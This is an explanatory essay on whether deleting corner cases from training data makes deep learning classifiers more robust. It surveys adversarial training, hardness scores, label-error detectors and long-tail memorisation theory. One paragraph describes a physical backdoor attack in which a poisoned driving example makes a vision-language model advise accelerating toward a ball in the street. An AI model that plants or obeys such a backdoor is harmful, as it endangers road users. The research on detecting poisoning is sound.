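# Removing corner cases from training data: what it does and does not do for the robustness of deep learning systems

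## What corner cases are and what robustness means

A corner case is an input that a trained model gets wrong or nearly wrong. Many corner cases are rare or ambiguous; others are mislabeled or resemble members of another class. Deep learning systems are neural networks, programs with adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure fits to a large collection of examples. Most such collections contain corner cases, which developers can delete before training the network again. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes the network more robust, meaning less likely to err when its inputs or surroundings change.

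*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) scored images by how well the rest of the data represents them. Networks trained only on the well-represented images were harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. They lost a little accuracy, almost all of it on unusual test images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted the 10,000 hardest of 50,000 training photographs and trained a network on the rest to resist attack. The share of test images on which it withstood attack rose from 51.80% to 53.36%.

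Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and compared the networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. For 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, they estimated that exactly one training image raised the chance of a right answer by at least 15 percentage points. Deleting such an image has almost no effect on accuracy for the average test input but greatly lowers it for one or two rare ones. So if removing corner cases makes a network more resistant to attack, the network may really be more robust, or its weakness may have moved to inputs that few people test.

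### Training sets, test sets and the usual image collections

Most of this research concerns classification, in which a model assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit the model to a training set of examples with recorded classes (labels), then evaluate it on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. An image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The model divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. If an image is near the boundary, a small change in the right direction will change the model's answer.

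The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so inputs that are rare in the training set are also rare in the test set. A model can fail on nearly all of them and still get a good test score.

Five public image collections recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour photographs of digits on house fronts, about 73,000 for training and 26,000 for testing.
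- CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs but spreads them over 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class.
- ImageNet, in its most common version, holds about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more that usually serve as the test set.

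Feldman and Zhang found that single training examples matter much less on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has thousands of them, than on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. A removal experiment on MNIST will therefore tend to understate how much rare examples matter. There is also a gap between all five datasets and the systems that worry safety engineers. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) noted that researchers had tried most robust training techniques on the smaller datasets and only sometimes on ImageNet. Very few had been rigorously tested on tasks such as finding the pedestrians in a street scene.

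### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Attackers usually make one by raising the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts every pixel a little in that direction. The fast gradient sign method does this once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does it many times in smaller steps, and brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original whenever a step takes it too far. Both methods need access to the model's parameters, but an attacker without that access can train a stand-in model and use it to build the attack.

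Researchers disagree about how much adversarial examples matter outside security. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an audit catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, treats them as signs of weaknesses in the model that matter even when nobody is attacking it. Houben and colleagues regard them as perhaps more of a security problem than a safety problem.

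Ordinary training fits the parameters to the training examples as they are. Adversarial training first perturbs each example to do as much damage as the limit allows, and fits the parameters to the result. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ; θ)

where xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its label, f the model, L the loss, δᵢ the perturbation and ε the limit on its size. In practice the procedure alternates: attack the current network, adjust the parameters on the attacked images, attack again. A training example that lies closer to the boundary than ε can end up on the wrong side at every round, which is one reason to expect hard examples to behave differently here than in ordinary training.

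### Two meanings of "corner case"

The formal definition comes from Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*. For a model DL, they define the set of corner cases as

{ x | DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x) }, with 0 < |perturbation| ≤ ε

or in words, the inputs for which some small perturbation leads to an answer other than the true label. The set takes in inputs that the model already gets wrong, and also inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. (To find them, Ouyang and colleagues use surprise adequacy, a score of how far an input's internal activations lie from those of training examples of its class.) Rarity plays no part in the definition. Membership depends on the model, so retraining changes the set, and on ε, since with a generous enough limit almost every input qualifies.

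Engineers, by contrast, usually mean a rare situation that the system must still handle. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls onto the road from behind a parked vehicle, but their entry on corner cases also mentions data from class boundaries, so it mixes the two meanings. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) also requires relevance, defining a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image and a pedestrian who behaves erratically far away are both unpredictable, but they do not count because they do not matter for the driving.

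Bolte and colleagues complained that the field had no accepted definition of a corner case, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) made the same complaint two years later. Some papers still define corner cases by the driving situation. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests language models that take video as input, describes corner cases as unexpected or unusual driving situations, often rare and potentially hazardous, such as cargo dropped on the street.

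An input can meet one definition and fail the other. Carlini and colleagues found that models classify the MNIST digit "1" with extremely high confidence, but that a small perturbation can turn a "1" into another class. A plain handwritten "1" is therefore a corner case in the formal sense even for modest values of ε, though no engineer would list it as a rare situation. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point to the traffic jam as an example of the opposite mismatch. One catalogue of driving scenarios lists it as an anomaly, while automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Such a system presumably recognises the cars around it well enough that a small perturbation would not change the result, in which case the scene is not a corner case in the formal sense.

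Schmidt and colleagues instead propose defining corner cases relative to the training data. On their definition, a new input x̃ with label ỹ is a corner case if and only if P(x̃, ỹ) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. They conclude that adding examples of a situation to the training set stops it from being a corner case, so fog is no longer a corner case for a model that has trained on it. The definition also implies, though they do not dwell on it, that deleting every foggy scene from the training set makes fog a corner case.

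The term "corner case" causes confusion because it can refer to different kinds of examples. Bolte and colleagues want to detect corner cases in recorded video so that developers can store them and train on them more often than they naturally occur. Researchers who study removal discard difficult examples from the training data. The two practices conflict only to the extent that they involve the same examples, and often they involve different ones.

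### What a filter for corner cases can catch

A filter of this kind scores every training example and marks those with the most extreme scores for deletion. An example can be difficult for at least five reasons, and the score does not distinguish between them.

The simplest kind of corner case is a label error. When Carlini and colleagues ranked the MNIST images labelled "3", a mislabelled "9" appeared at the outlier end. Deleting it loses nothing, but correcting its label would be better.

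Some images are ambiguous. In Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the same researchers found a large cluster of sneakers that appeared indistinguishable from some of the images labelled "ankle boot". Either label is defensible for these sneakers. Deleting the cluster makes the two classes easier to separate in the dataset, but it doesn't make new images of boot-like sneakers any easier to classify.

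An atypical example is correct but unusual. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found digits with very thick strokes or a heavy slant among the highest-scoring MNIST images. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) compares 13 methods for finding hard examples. It warns that developers should not necessarily discard atypical examples and may even need to gather more of them.

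Corrupted inputs are faulty recordings. Schmidt and colleagues mention overexposure that affects a large part of the camera image. Seedat and colleagues place noisy and pixelated images among the outliers, which they regard as candidates for filtering. Filtering suits a one-off fault in data collection, but it is much less suitable for overexposure from low sun, which a car will encounter again.

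Finally, an attacker may have planted the example. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) concerns driving systems that take in images and answer in text. In one case, a soccer ball lies in the middle of the street, and the attacker replaces the original advice to stop with advice to accelerate suddenly. The picture closely resembles the ball behind the parked vehicle in the Fraunhofer catalogue, so a filter based only on how unusual a picture is would treat the poisoned example and the valuable one alike.

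Seedat and colleagues use probability to make some of these distinctions. Label errors change the relation between inputs and labels but not the inputs themselves. Outliers, which include corrupted images, are inputs that the normal data-generating process never produces, while atypical examples are inputs it rarely produces. This distinction is exact in theory, but a developer looking at a single odd image cannot easily tell which kind it is.

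Measurements also do not reliably separate unusual or hard examples from label errors. Feldman and Zhang computed memorisation values, which measure how much more often a network gets an example right when it was trained on that example than when it was not. When they inspected the images with high values, they found a mixture of atypical examples, outliers and label errors. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports a similar problem with prediction entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy stays high for mislabelled images throughout training, but it does not reliably distinguish them from hard images with correct labels.

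### Measures of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated strength. The strength must be stated because any model looks robust against a weak attack or at a small ε.

The robustness radius belongs to a single input. It is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer:

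r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Carlini and colleagues estimate an input's radius with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The attack may miss a smaller one, so the estimate can be too large but never too small. Robust accuracy at limit ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose radius exceeds ε. The average radius is a less reliable measure of robustness, because it can rise while robust accuracy stays the same. This happens if removing corner cases pushes the decision boundary further from images whose radius already exceeded ε.

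None of this covers natural changes in conditions, such as fog, dirt or sensor noise. Houben and colleagues call accuracy under such changes corruption robustness, and measuring it requires test images that contain them. For some systems, only this kind of robustness matters. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, divides robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and tolerance of natural variation. Its worked example considers how likely a deliberate attack would be, then requires evidence only on natural variation. A gain in robust accuracy from removing corner cases would therefore not strengthen that safety argument.

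Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the class or subgroup where the model does worst. In an invented test set of 1,000 road scenes, 950 are in clear weather and 50 are in fog. A model that gets 930 clear scenes and 40 foggy ones right has a clean accuracy of 97%. If removing corner cases from its training data changes those counts to 945 and 25, clean accuracy stays at 97%, but worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

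A model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. When Lee and colleagues deleted the 10,000 hardest training examples from CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.56 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 2.49, from 87.19% to 84.70%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that is a net gain of 156 images classified correctly under attack and a net loss of 249 classified correctly without one. Deleting the 10,000 easiest examples instead left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.27%, and cut robust accuracy to 49.71%. These averages over the whole test set don't show whether the loss of 249 images is spread evenly or comes mostly from a few rare kinds of image.

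## How corner cases are picked out, and how often the filter is wrong

The filter's score and cut-off determine which examples it deletes, and so whether removal lowers accuracy on a few rare kinds of image. Some scores compare an example with its neighbours. Others use the network's confidence in the recorded label, or the network's behaviour over many rounds of training.

### Surprise adequacy

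When a network processes an image, each unit in a layer produces a number called its activation. The activations of one layer form a vector, and images that the network treats alike have vectors close together. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) measures distances between these vectors. Kim and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for judging test sets (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021, *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*), and Ouyang and colleagues later adapted it to detect corner cases.

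To score an input x, the method finds the training example of the same class with the nearest activations, xₐ. It then finds the example of any other class that lies nearest to xₐ, and calls it x_b. With α(x) for the activation vector of x, the score is

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

In an invented example, one image lies at distance 2 from its nearest neighbour of the same class, and that neighbour lies at distance 8 from the nearest example of another class, so the image scores 2/8 = 0.25. A second image, with distances of 6 and 4, scores 1.5. A cut-off of 1 would keep the first image and remove the second, along with any other example that is further from its nearest same-class neighbour than that neighbour is from the nearest example of another class. Ouyang and colleagues do not fix a value for the cut-off. A training example must be left out of its own search, because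 otherwise its nearest neighbour would be itself, at distance zero.

A score above 1 does not prove that an example is near the decision boundary. The second image could lie anywhere from 2 to 10 away from x_b, so it may be on the far side of its own class. In Ouyang and colleagues' first modification, the denominator is the distance from x itself to the nearest example of another class. A score above 1 then means that x is closer to some example of another class than to any example of its own class.

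If two rare images of the same class lie very close together, the numerator is close to zero and both look ordinary. Ouyang and colleagues' second modification therefore replaces the individual neighbours with the centres of the two classes. A class centre gives little information about the region near the boundary, so the third modification uses the centre of a small neighbourhood around each of xₐ and x_b, with 20 examples in their experiments.

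They measured how well each version ranked misclassified test images above correctly classified ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly classified one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On MNIST, using the last layer, the original score reached an AUC of 0.976 and the third modification 0.997. On photographs of metal castings, some of them defective, the AUCs were 0.799 and 0.991.

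These results depend on details that a developer has to choose. Weiss and colleagues cite a case in which switching to another layer of the same model lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.82. Their formula also uses the class that the model predicts, while a filter for training data would more naturally use the recorded label. For example, a handwritten 9 with the label "3" scores high when compared with the other 3s, because it is far from them. But if the network predicts "9", the predicted-class version compares it with the 9s and gives it an ordinary score.

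### Confidence, loss and the error vector

It is cheaper to read a score off the network's output. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that it gives to the recorded label y:

L = −log p_y

A probability of 0.9 for the label gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. Ranking examples by lowest confidence in the label therefore gives the same order as ranking them by highest loss.

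The moment of measurement matters, because networks tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise wrong labels later. By the end of training, a label error may have a low loss. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared several ways around this, most of which average over epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). They also tested the logit margin. Logits are the raw class scores z that the network converts into probabilities, and the margin is

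M = (largest z_k among the other classes k) − z_y

A positive margin means that the network prefers some other class to the recorded one.

The error-vector norm, EL2N, uses all the probabilities at once. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

where p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, y is a vector with 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere, and E is an average over training runs. They used ten runs and took the score after only a few epochs. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the first class, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the norm is about 0.37. If the label is the second class, it is about 1.07. The maximum is √2, or about 1.41.

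Paul and colleagues designed EL2N to find examples worth keeping. It approximates the size of an example's gradient, which is the adjustment the example would make to the network's parameters. That size limits how much leaving the example out of one training step can change the loss on any other example. An example with a low score therefore has little influence on what the network learns in that step, while one with a high score may have a lot. High scorers include some of the most useful examples and some of the worst, and the very highest included unrepresentative outliers, objects at odd angles and label errors.

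### Learning stability and memorisation value

Learning stability comes from adversarial training. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, count how often the network classifies the attacked version of an example correctly over the T epochs of training:

s(x) = (number of epochs t with f_t(x + δ) = y) / T

Here f_t is the network at epoch t and δ is the perturbation. An image that the network classifies correctly under attack in 85 of 100 epochs has a stability of 0.85. A filter would remove the images with the lowest stability. The values vary a lot with the set-up, but Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of images stayed consistent across random starting points, training methods and network designs.

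For a training procedure A, a dataset S and an example i, Feldman and Zhang write the memorisation value as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without i]

where h is the trained network and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If networks get an image right 99% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% of the time when they haven't, its value is 0.79.

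Computing this directly would mean retraining many times without each example in turn. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.1, that comes to about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang's random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, avoid this, because every run counts towards the estimate for every example:

estimate for i = (share of runs that included i and got it right) − (share of runs that excluded i and got it right)

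where each share is taken within its own group of runs. For CIFAR-100 they trained 4,000 networks, so any given image was in the training set of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. The estimate describes training on 70% of the data, which is slightly different from training on all of it. They also tried a shortcut that retrained only the last layer of the network, and it failed completely at finding memorised examples.

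Networks usually fit whatever they train on, so the first term is close to 1 and most of the variation comes from the second. A high memorisation value therefore mostly means that a network trained on the rest of the data predicts a different label. Paul and colleagues compared memorisation values with EL2N and related scores on CIFAR-100 and found no correlation. Two teams that remove "hard" examples by different scores may therefore be removing quite different images.

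### How many of the removed images are sound

Counting a filter's mistakes requires knowing which examples are bad, so Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted the bad data themselves in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*. In one experiment, they corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, giving 90% of the chosen images a random wrong label and replacing the rest with composite pictures.

Their cleaner combined three signals: the share of an image's nearest neighbours that had a different label, its distance from the centre of its cluster, and its EL2N score. A statistical model then sorted the images into groups, and the cleaner kept the group with the highest share of clean images. (They used the true labels to choose that group, but a rule that simply kept the lowest-risk group made the same choice with two or three groups.)

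With two groups, the cleaner found 98.4% of the corrupted images, but only 33.48% of the images it removed were corrupted (its precision). On 50,000 images, those rates imply that it removed about 2,460 corrupted images and 4,890 sound ones.

This happened even though the ranking was good, with an AUC of 0.98. The cleaner removed only about a tenth of the sound images, but with 19 sound images for every corrupted one, that was still about twice the number of corrupted images. When Chen and colleagues corrupted 40% of the data instead, precision rose to 96.65%. The same caution applies to the high AUCs for surprise adequacy. Ouyang and colleagues' MNIST network misclassified only 83 of 10,000 test images, so even at a low false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber real errors.

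Chen and colleagues then examined which clean images the cleaner removed by mistake. They called a clean image hard if it fell in the top 20% of its class by learning difficulty. At 5% corruption, hard images made up 53.3% of the false removals. They do not state how many groups the cleaner used to get this result, so the percentage should not be applied to the 4,890 images above.

The split depends heavily on the definition of "hard". If only the top 10% count as hard, their share of the false removals falls to 18.2%, and if the top 30% count, it rises to 81.3%. Some overlap is also inevitable because the difficulty score is one of the cleaner's own inputs. A stricter count partly addresses this by including only hard images that were no further from their cluster's centre than the median for their class. These accounted for at most 14.6% of false removals. With the 20% definition, most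 of the hard images that the cleaner wrongly removed were therefore further from the centre than that median, roughly as one would expect of atypical examples.

At 40% corruption, hard clean images made up 0.12% of the false removals. Corrupted images probably fill almost the whole top fifth by difficulty at that level, which leaves hardly any clean images that could count as hard. I would therefore not read the low share as evidence that the cleaner learned to keep hard clean images.

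### Comparing filters that remove different numbers

Chen and colleagues mainly criticized a common way of comparing cleaners, in which each cleaner can remove any number of images and the one with the highest precision wins. Bad examples are concentrated at the top of any decent ranking, so a cleaner that stops early will have higher precision than one that continues further down the same list, even though it is no better at telling bad data from good.

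Their redesigned cleaner made fewer false removals because it removed fewer images overall. The original cleaner, with three groups, made 7,389 false removals on average across four levels of corruption. The redesign, with new signals and four groups, of which it kept two, made 2,289. The original signals with four groups made slightly fewer, at 2,054. When every four-group version had to remove as many images as the three-group original, each made about 7,560 false removals. The four-group versions also missed more of the planted outliers, removing about three-quarters of them, while the three-group original removed 96%.

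One remedy is to fix the number of removals, and another is to fix recall, the share of bad examples that each cleaner has to find. Fixing recall can reverse a result. A version without the difficulty signal looked best when each cleaner set its own cut-off. But when it had to find as many corrupted images as the others, it made more than three times as many false removals as they did at 5% corruption.

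Some cleaners are still better than others, at least when much of the data is corrupted and the developer wants to catch nearly all of it. At 40% corruption, finding 98% of the corrupted images meant removing 80.3% of the sound ones with the two-group ranking, but only 14.3% with the four-group ranking.

### Label errors made by people

Random wrong labels are fairly easy to find, because a truck labelled "frog" looks nothing like a frog. People make more plausible mistakes. Pickler and colleagues tested label-error detectors on both kinds of error. They made every detector flag exactly as many examples as there were errors, so that no detector removed more than another. Each missed error therefore means that one correctly labelled example was flagged instead, so the share of errors missed equals the share of flags that are wrong.

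The table gives that share for two scores. One is the loss at the final epoch, and the other, which Pickler and colleagues recommend, is the logit margin of the predicted probabilities averaged over all epochs. "Paired" errors swap each class with one particular other class. CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, in a cleaner and a noisier version. Clothing1M and Food-101N are large collections of photographs with naturally occurring label errors.

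| Dataset and type of error | Labels that are wrong | Flags that are wrong, final loss | Flags that are wrong, averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 20% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, cleaner version | 9.0% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisier version | 40.2% | 15.8% | 12.6% |
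| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 43.8% | 35.1% |

The choice of score matters most for paired errors on CIFAR-100, where final loss is wrong about half the time. No score was best everywhere, and more elaborate methods were not reliably better. A popular precaution is to train separate networks so that no network scores an example it was trained on, but this usually made the results worse.

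With real label errors, even the recommended score flagged between one in eight and one in three of the sound examples. These figures make a filter that deletes examples look somewhat better than it would be in practice. The detectors were given the number of errors to look for, which a developer rarely knows. Pickler and colleagues also assumed that an expert would check and correct each flagged label, so a wrong flag would waste some of the expert's time rather than remove a sound example from the training data.

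### Flagged apps that the model needed

*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) tested deletion on a dataset of 870,514 apps. Apps were labeled "removed" if they had disappeared from the Google Play store by a second observation and "stable" if they were still there. The model is supposed to predict which apps break the store's rules, but the labels are often wrong for that purpose because some developers withdraw harmless apps and some spam apps have not been caught yet. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, not a neural network.

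Three detectors picked out possible corner cases. The first flagged apps with unusual features, the second flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the opposite label, and the third flagged apps that a simple classifier gave the opposite label. Together they flagged about 45% of the dataset, but only 7,598 apps, less than 1%, were flagged by all three.

Removing the flagged apps never raised the model's AUC on the test set, which was 0.7908 when the model was trained on all the apps. Removing the apps that all three detectors had flagged lowered it by 0.0009, and removing those flagged by the simple classifier lowered it by 0.0227. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smallest of these differences may be noise. They also had to leave the test set uncleaned to avoid a circular evaluation, so a model that followed the store's rules more closely could score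 lower where the test labels were wrong.

The loss of data explains only part of the drop. The neighbour detector removed 162,690 apps from the training set and the classifier removed 185,451, which is not much more, yet the drop was four times as large with the classifier. The authors think the classifier flagged many difficult apps that the model needed to place its decision boundary.

A model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged scored an AUC of 0.2518, far below chance, so it had learned the relation between features and labels backwards. The paper presents this as evidence of systematic label errors, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because two of the detectors select apps whose features point to the opposite label. A model trained on such apps would learn a reversed relation even if the labels were correct and the apps were genuine exceptions. Training on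 apps flagged only for unusual features gave an AUC of 0.6039, so many of those labels were probably correct.

An outside check is more convincing. Mohsen and colleagues had earlier compiled lists of removed apps that two malware scanners also rated as suspicious. Apps flagged by all three detectors appeared on the strictest list at 0.43 times the expected rate, which suggests that the detectors did find apps removed for some other reason. But 55 flagged apps were on that list, so their labels were flagged as doubtful by all three detectors even though the results from both scanners matched those labels.

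### Why a label error and a lone valid example look alike

A set of handwritten digits might contain two images labelled "3". One is a mislabelled 9. The other is a 3 written in a style that nobody else in the dataset uses and that resembles a 9.

Both images lie far from the other 3s and close to the 9s, so both have high surprise adequacy. A network that has learned the usual shapes gives "3" a low probability for both, so their loss and EL2N are high. It will often misclassify both during adversarial training, so their learning stability is low. A network that has not trained on the image classifies it as a 9, while one that has trained on it can memorise the label "3", so both memorisation values are close to 1.

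All of these scores are computed from the image, its label and the rest of the dataset. If the image is the only one of its kind, nothing in the rest of the dataset shows whether its label is right. Averaging over more runs makes the score more precise but doesn't add the missing information. (Feldman has a theoretical argument to the same effect.)

The measurements are consistent with this, since atypical images and label errors both appear among the highest memorisation values and EL2N scores. Dong and colleagues inspected the least stable images in CIFAR-10 and concluded that they were not simply label errors, though many looked ambiguous. Simple arithmetic supports this conclusion. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues cite a survey by Northcutt and colleagues that found label errors in at least 3.3% of examples, on average, across ten common datasets. If CIFAR-10's training set had a 3.3%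 error rate, 1,650 of its images would be mislabelled. A filter that removes the 10,000 hardest images, as Lee and colleagues' did, would then remove at least 8,350 with correct labels.

If there were a second valid example in the same style, each would make the other's label easier to predict, and their memorisation values should fall. Surprise adequacy in its original version would also fall, since each image would have a close neighbour with the same label. Ouyang and colleagues designed their second modification to remove this effect, because they wanted to detect rare inputs even when they come in pairs. That makes sense for a detector, but a filter that deletes what it detects would lose one of the few signs that a rare example is valid. The sign is not foolproof, since Weiss and colleagues point out that an odd input can also look unsurprising because it lies next to a faulty training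 example.

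## Theory: why removal could help and why it could hurt

A filter that cannot tell a lone valid example from a label error will delete both or keep both. Which is better depends on how much the valid example helps the network and how much the error harms it. The theory in Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) implies that deleting rare examples raises the error on unattacked inputs. Lee and colleagues built a model of adversarial training in which deleting hard examples raises robust accuracy. The two results concern different measures, so they do not contradict each other.

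### What one rare example is worth

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, divide by species, viewpoint and setting. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail.

Suppose one common form makes up 90% of all inputs and 100 rare forms make up 0.1% each. A developer collects 1,000 training examples. Each rare form has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never appearing, so on average about 63 rare forms appear at least once. The chance that a form appears exactly once is also about 37%, so about 37 of those 63 forms have only one example.

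Suppose also that the network classifies a form correctly only if it has trained on at least one example of it. A network trained on all the data misclassifies the 37 missing forms, which make up 3.7% of inputs. If a filter deletes all of the roughly 100 rare examples, the error rises to 10%. If it deletes only the examples of the 37 forms that appear exactly once, the error rises to 7.4%. Deleting 100 examples at random raises the error only to about 4.1%, because most of them come from the common form, and the network still has hundreds of other examples of that form.

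Feldman's main theorem extends this reasoning to any mixture of frequencies. In a special case, it gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

where a single example is the only one of its form in the training set. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of the forms that appear exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

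Here α is the frequency of a randomly drawn form and n is the number of training examples. In the example above, every rare form has a frequency of 0.001, so τ₁ is 0.001 and getting all 37 single examples wrong raises the error rate by 3.7 percentage points.

The theorem is about examples that the model fails to fit, and deleting an example is only one possible cause of that failure. If the remaining data already predicts the deleted example's label, the model will still get it right, and deleting it does no harm. Memorisation values measure how much the model's accuracy on an example depends on having that example in the training data, so in theory an example with a value near zero can be removed.

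Feldman also calculated the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common form has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Many image and text collections roughly follow this pattern. With 50,000 forms and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their form. In a ten-class problem, a model that does not fit these examples has about 7 percentage points more error than the best possible model, whose error is about 15%.

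Some indirect evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits the effect any one example can have on the model and so prevents it from memorising labels. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which accuracy on SVHN was 82.7% with private training and 92.8% without. On MNIST, where rare examples matter less, accuracy was 98% with private training and 99.2% without. Feldman expects better techniques to close only part of this gap.

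### Why a filter cannot keep only the useful ones

Learning from an example that appears only once in the training data often adds almost nothing to accuracy. If a form makes up one in a million inputs, learning it improves accuracy by one in a million. Feldman calls such forms outliers. He uses "atypical" for forms with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. These are common enough to affect accuracy, even though they may appear only once in the training data.

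One of his examples mixes the two. Half of all inputs come from n/2 atypical forms, each with frequency 1/n, and the other half come from n²/2 outlier forms, each with frequency 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 training examples, about 184 would each be the only example of an atypical form, and about 500 would each be the only example of an outlier form. Those 184 atypical forms make up 18.4% of future inputs, while the 500 outlier forms make up 0.05%. A developer who knew the frequencies could delete the 500 with almost no loss of accuracy. But each of the 684 forms appears only once in the training data, so the developer can't tell from the data which ones are likely to appear again. The model therefore has to fit all 684 examples to guarantee that it fits the 184 atypical ones.

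The argument requires enough forms with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that without them, ignoring single examples increases error by a negligible amount, however many there are. If a dataset contained only very common forms and one-in-a-million oddities, a filter could safely delete every oddity.

Wrong labels reduce the benefit of fitting a single example but do not necessarily eliminate it. Feldman multiplies the increase in expected error from not fitting the example by a confidence margin, which is the probability that its recorded label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the increase is 0.7 × τ₁, so the best policy is still to fit every such example, even though one in five of the labels is wrong.

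A mislabelled example of a common form is different, because the other examples of that form show the correct label. Fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm. In theory, deleting an example does little harm when its neighbours have a different label, but much more when it has no neighbours. The odd "3" that resembles a 9 is an exception, because its label is correct even though its neighbours are labelled 9.

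### How far the long-tail theory reaches

No two photographs are identical, so fitting one in training is useful only if it also improves predictions for others of the same form. Feldman calls this effect coupling. The weaker it is, the less accuracy a model loses by not fitting an example. He proves that coupling is strong for nearest-neighbour methods when forms are well separated, and for some linear classifiers in very high dimensions. For deep networks he argues only that strong coupling is likely, because their last layers share some properties with both kinds of method.

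The loss of accuracy also differs between groups. Feldman considers an example with ten classes, 5,000 forms whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and an algorithm whose memorisation values cannot exceed 0.5. With 50,000 training examples, this limit adds 1.5 percentage points to the lowest possible error, which is 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, the lowest possible error is 11.3% and the limit adds 3.5 points. If two groups of these sizes share one dataset, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one, and the average accuracy will mostly reflect the larger group.

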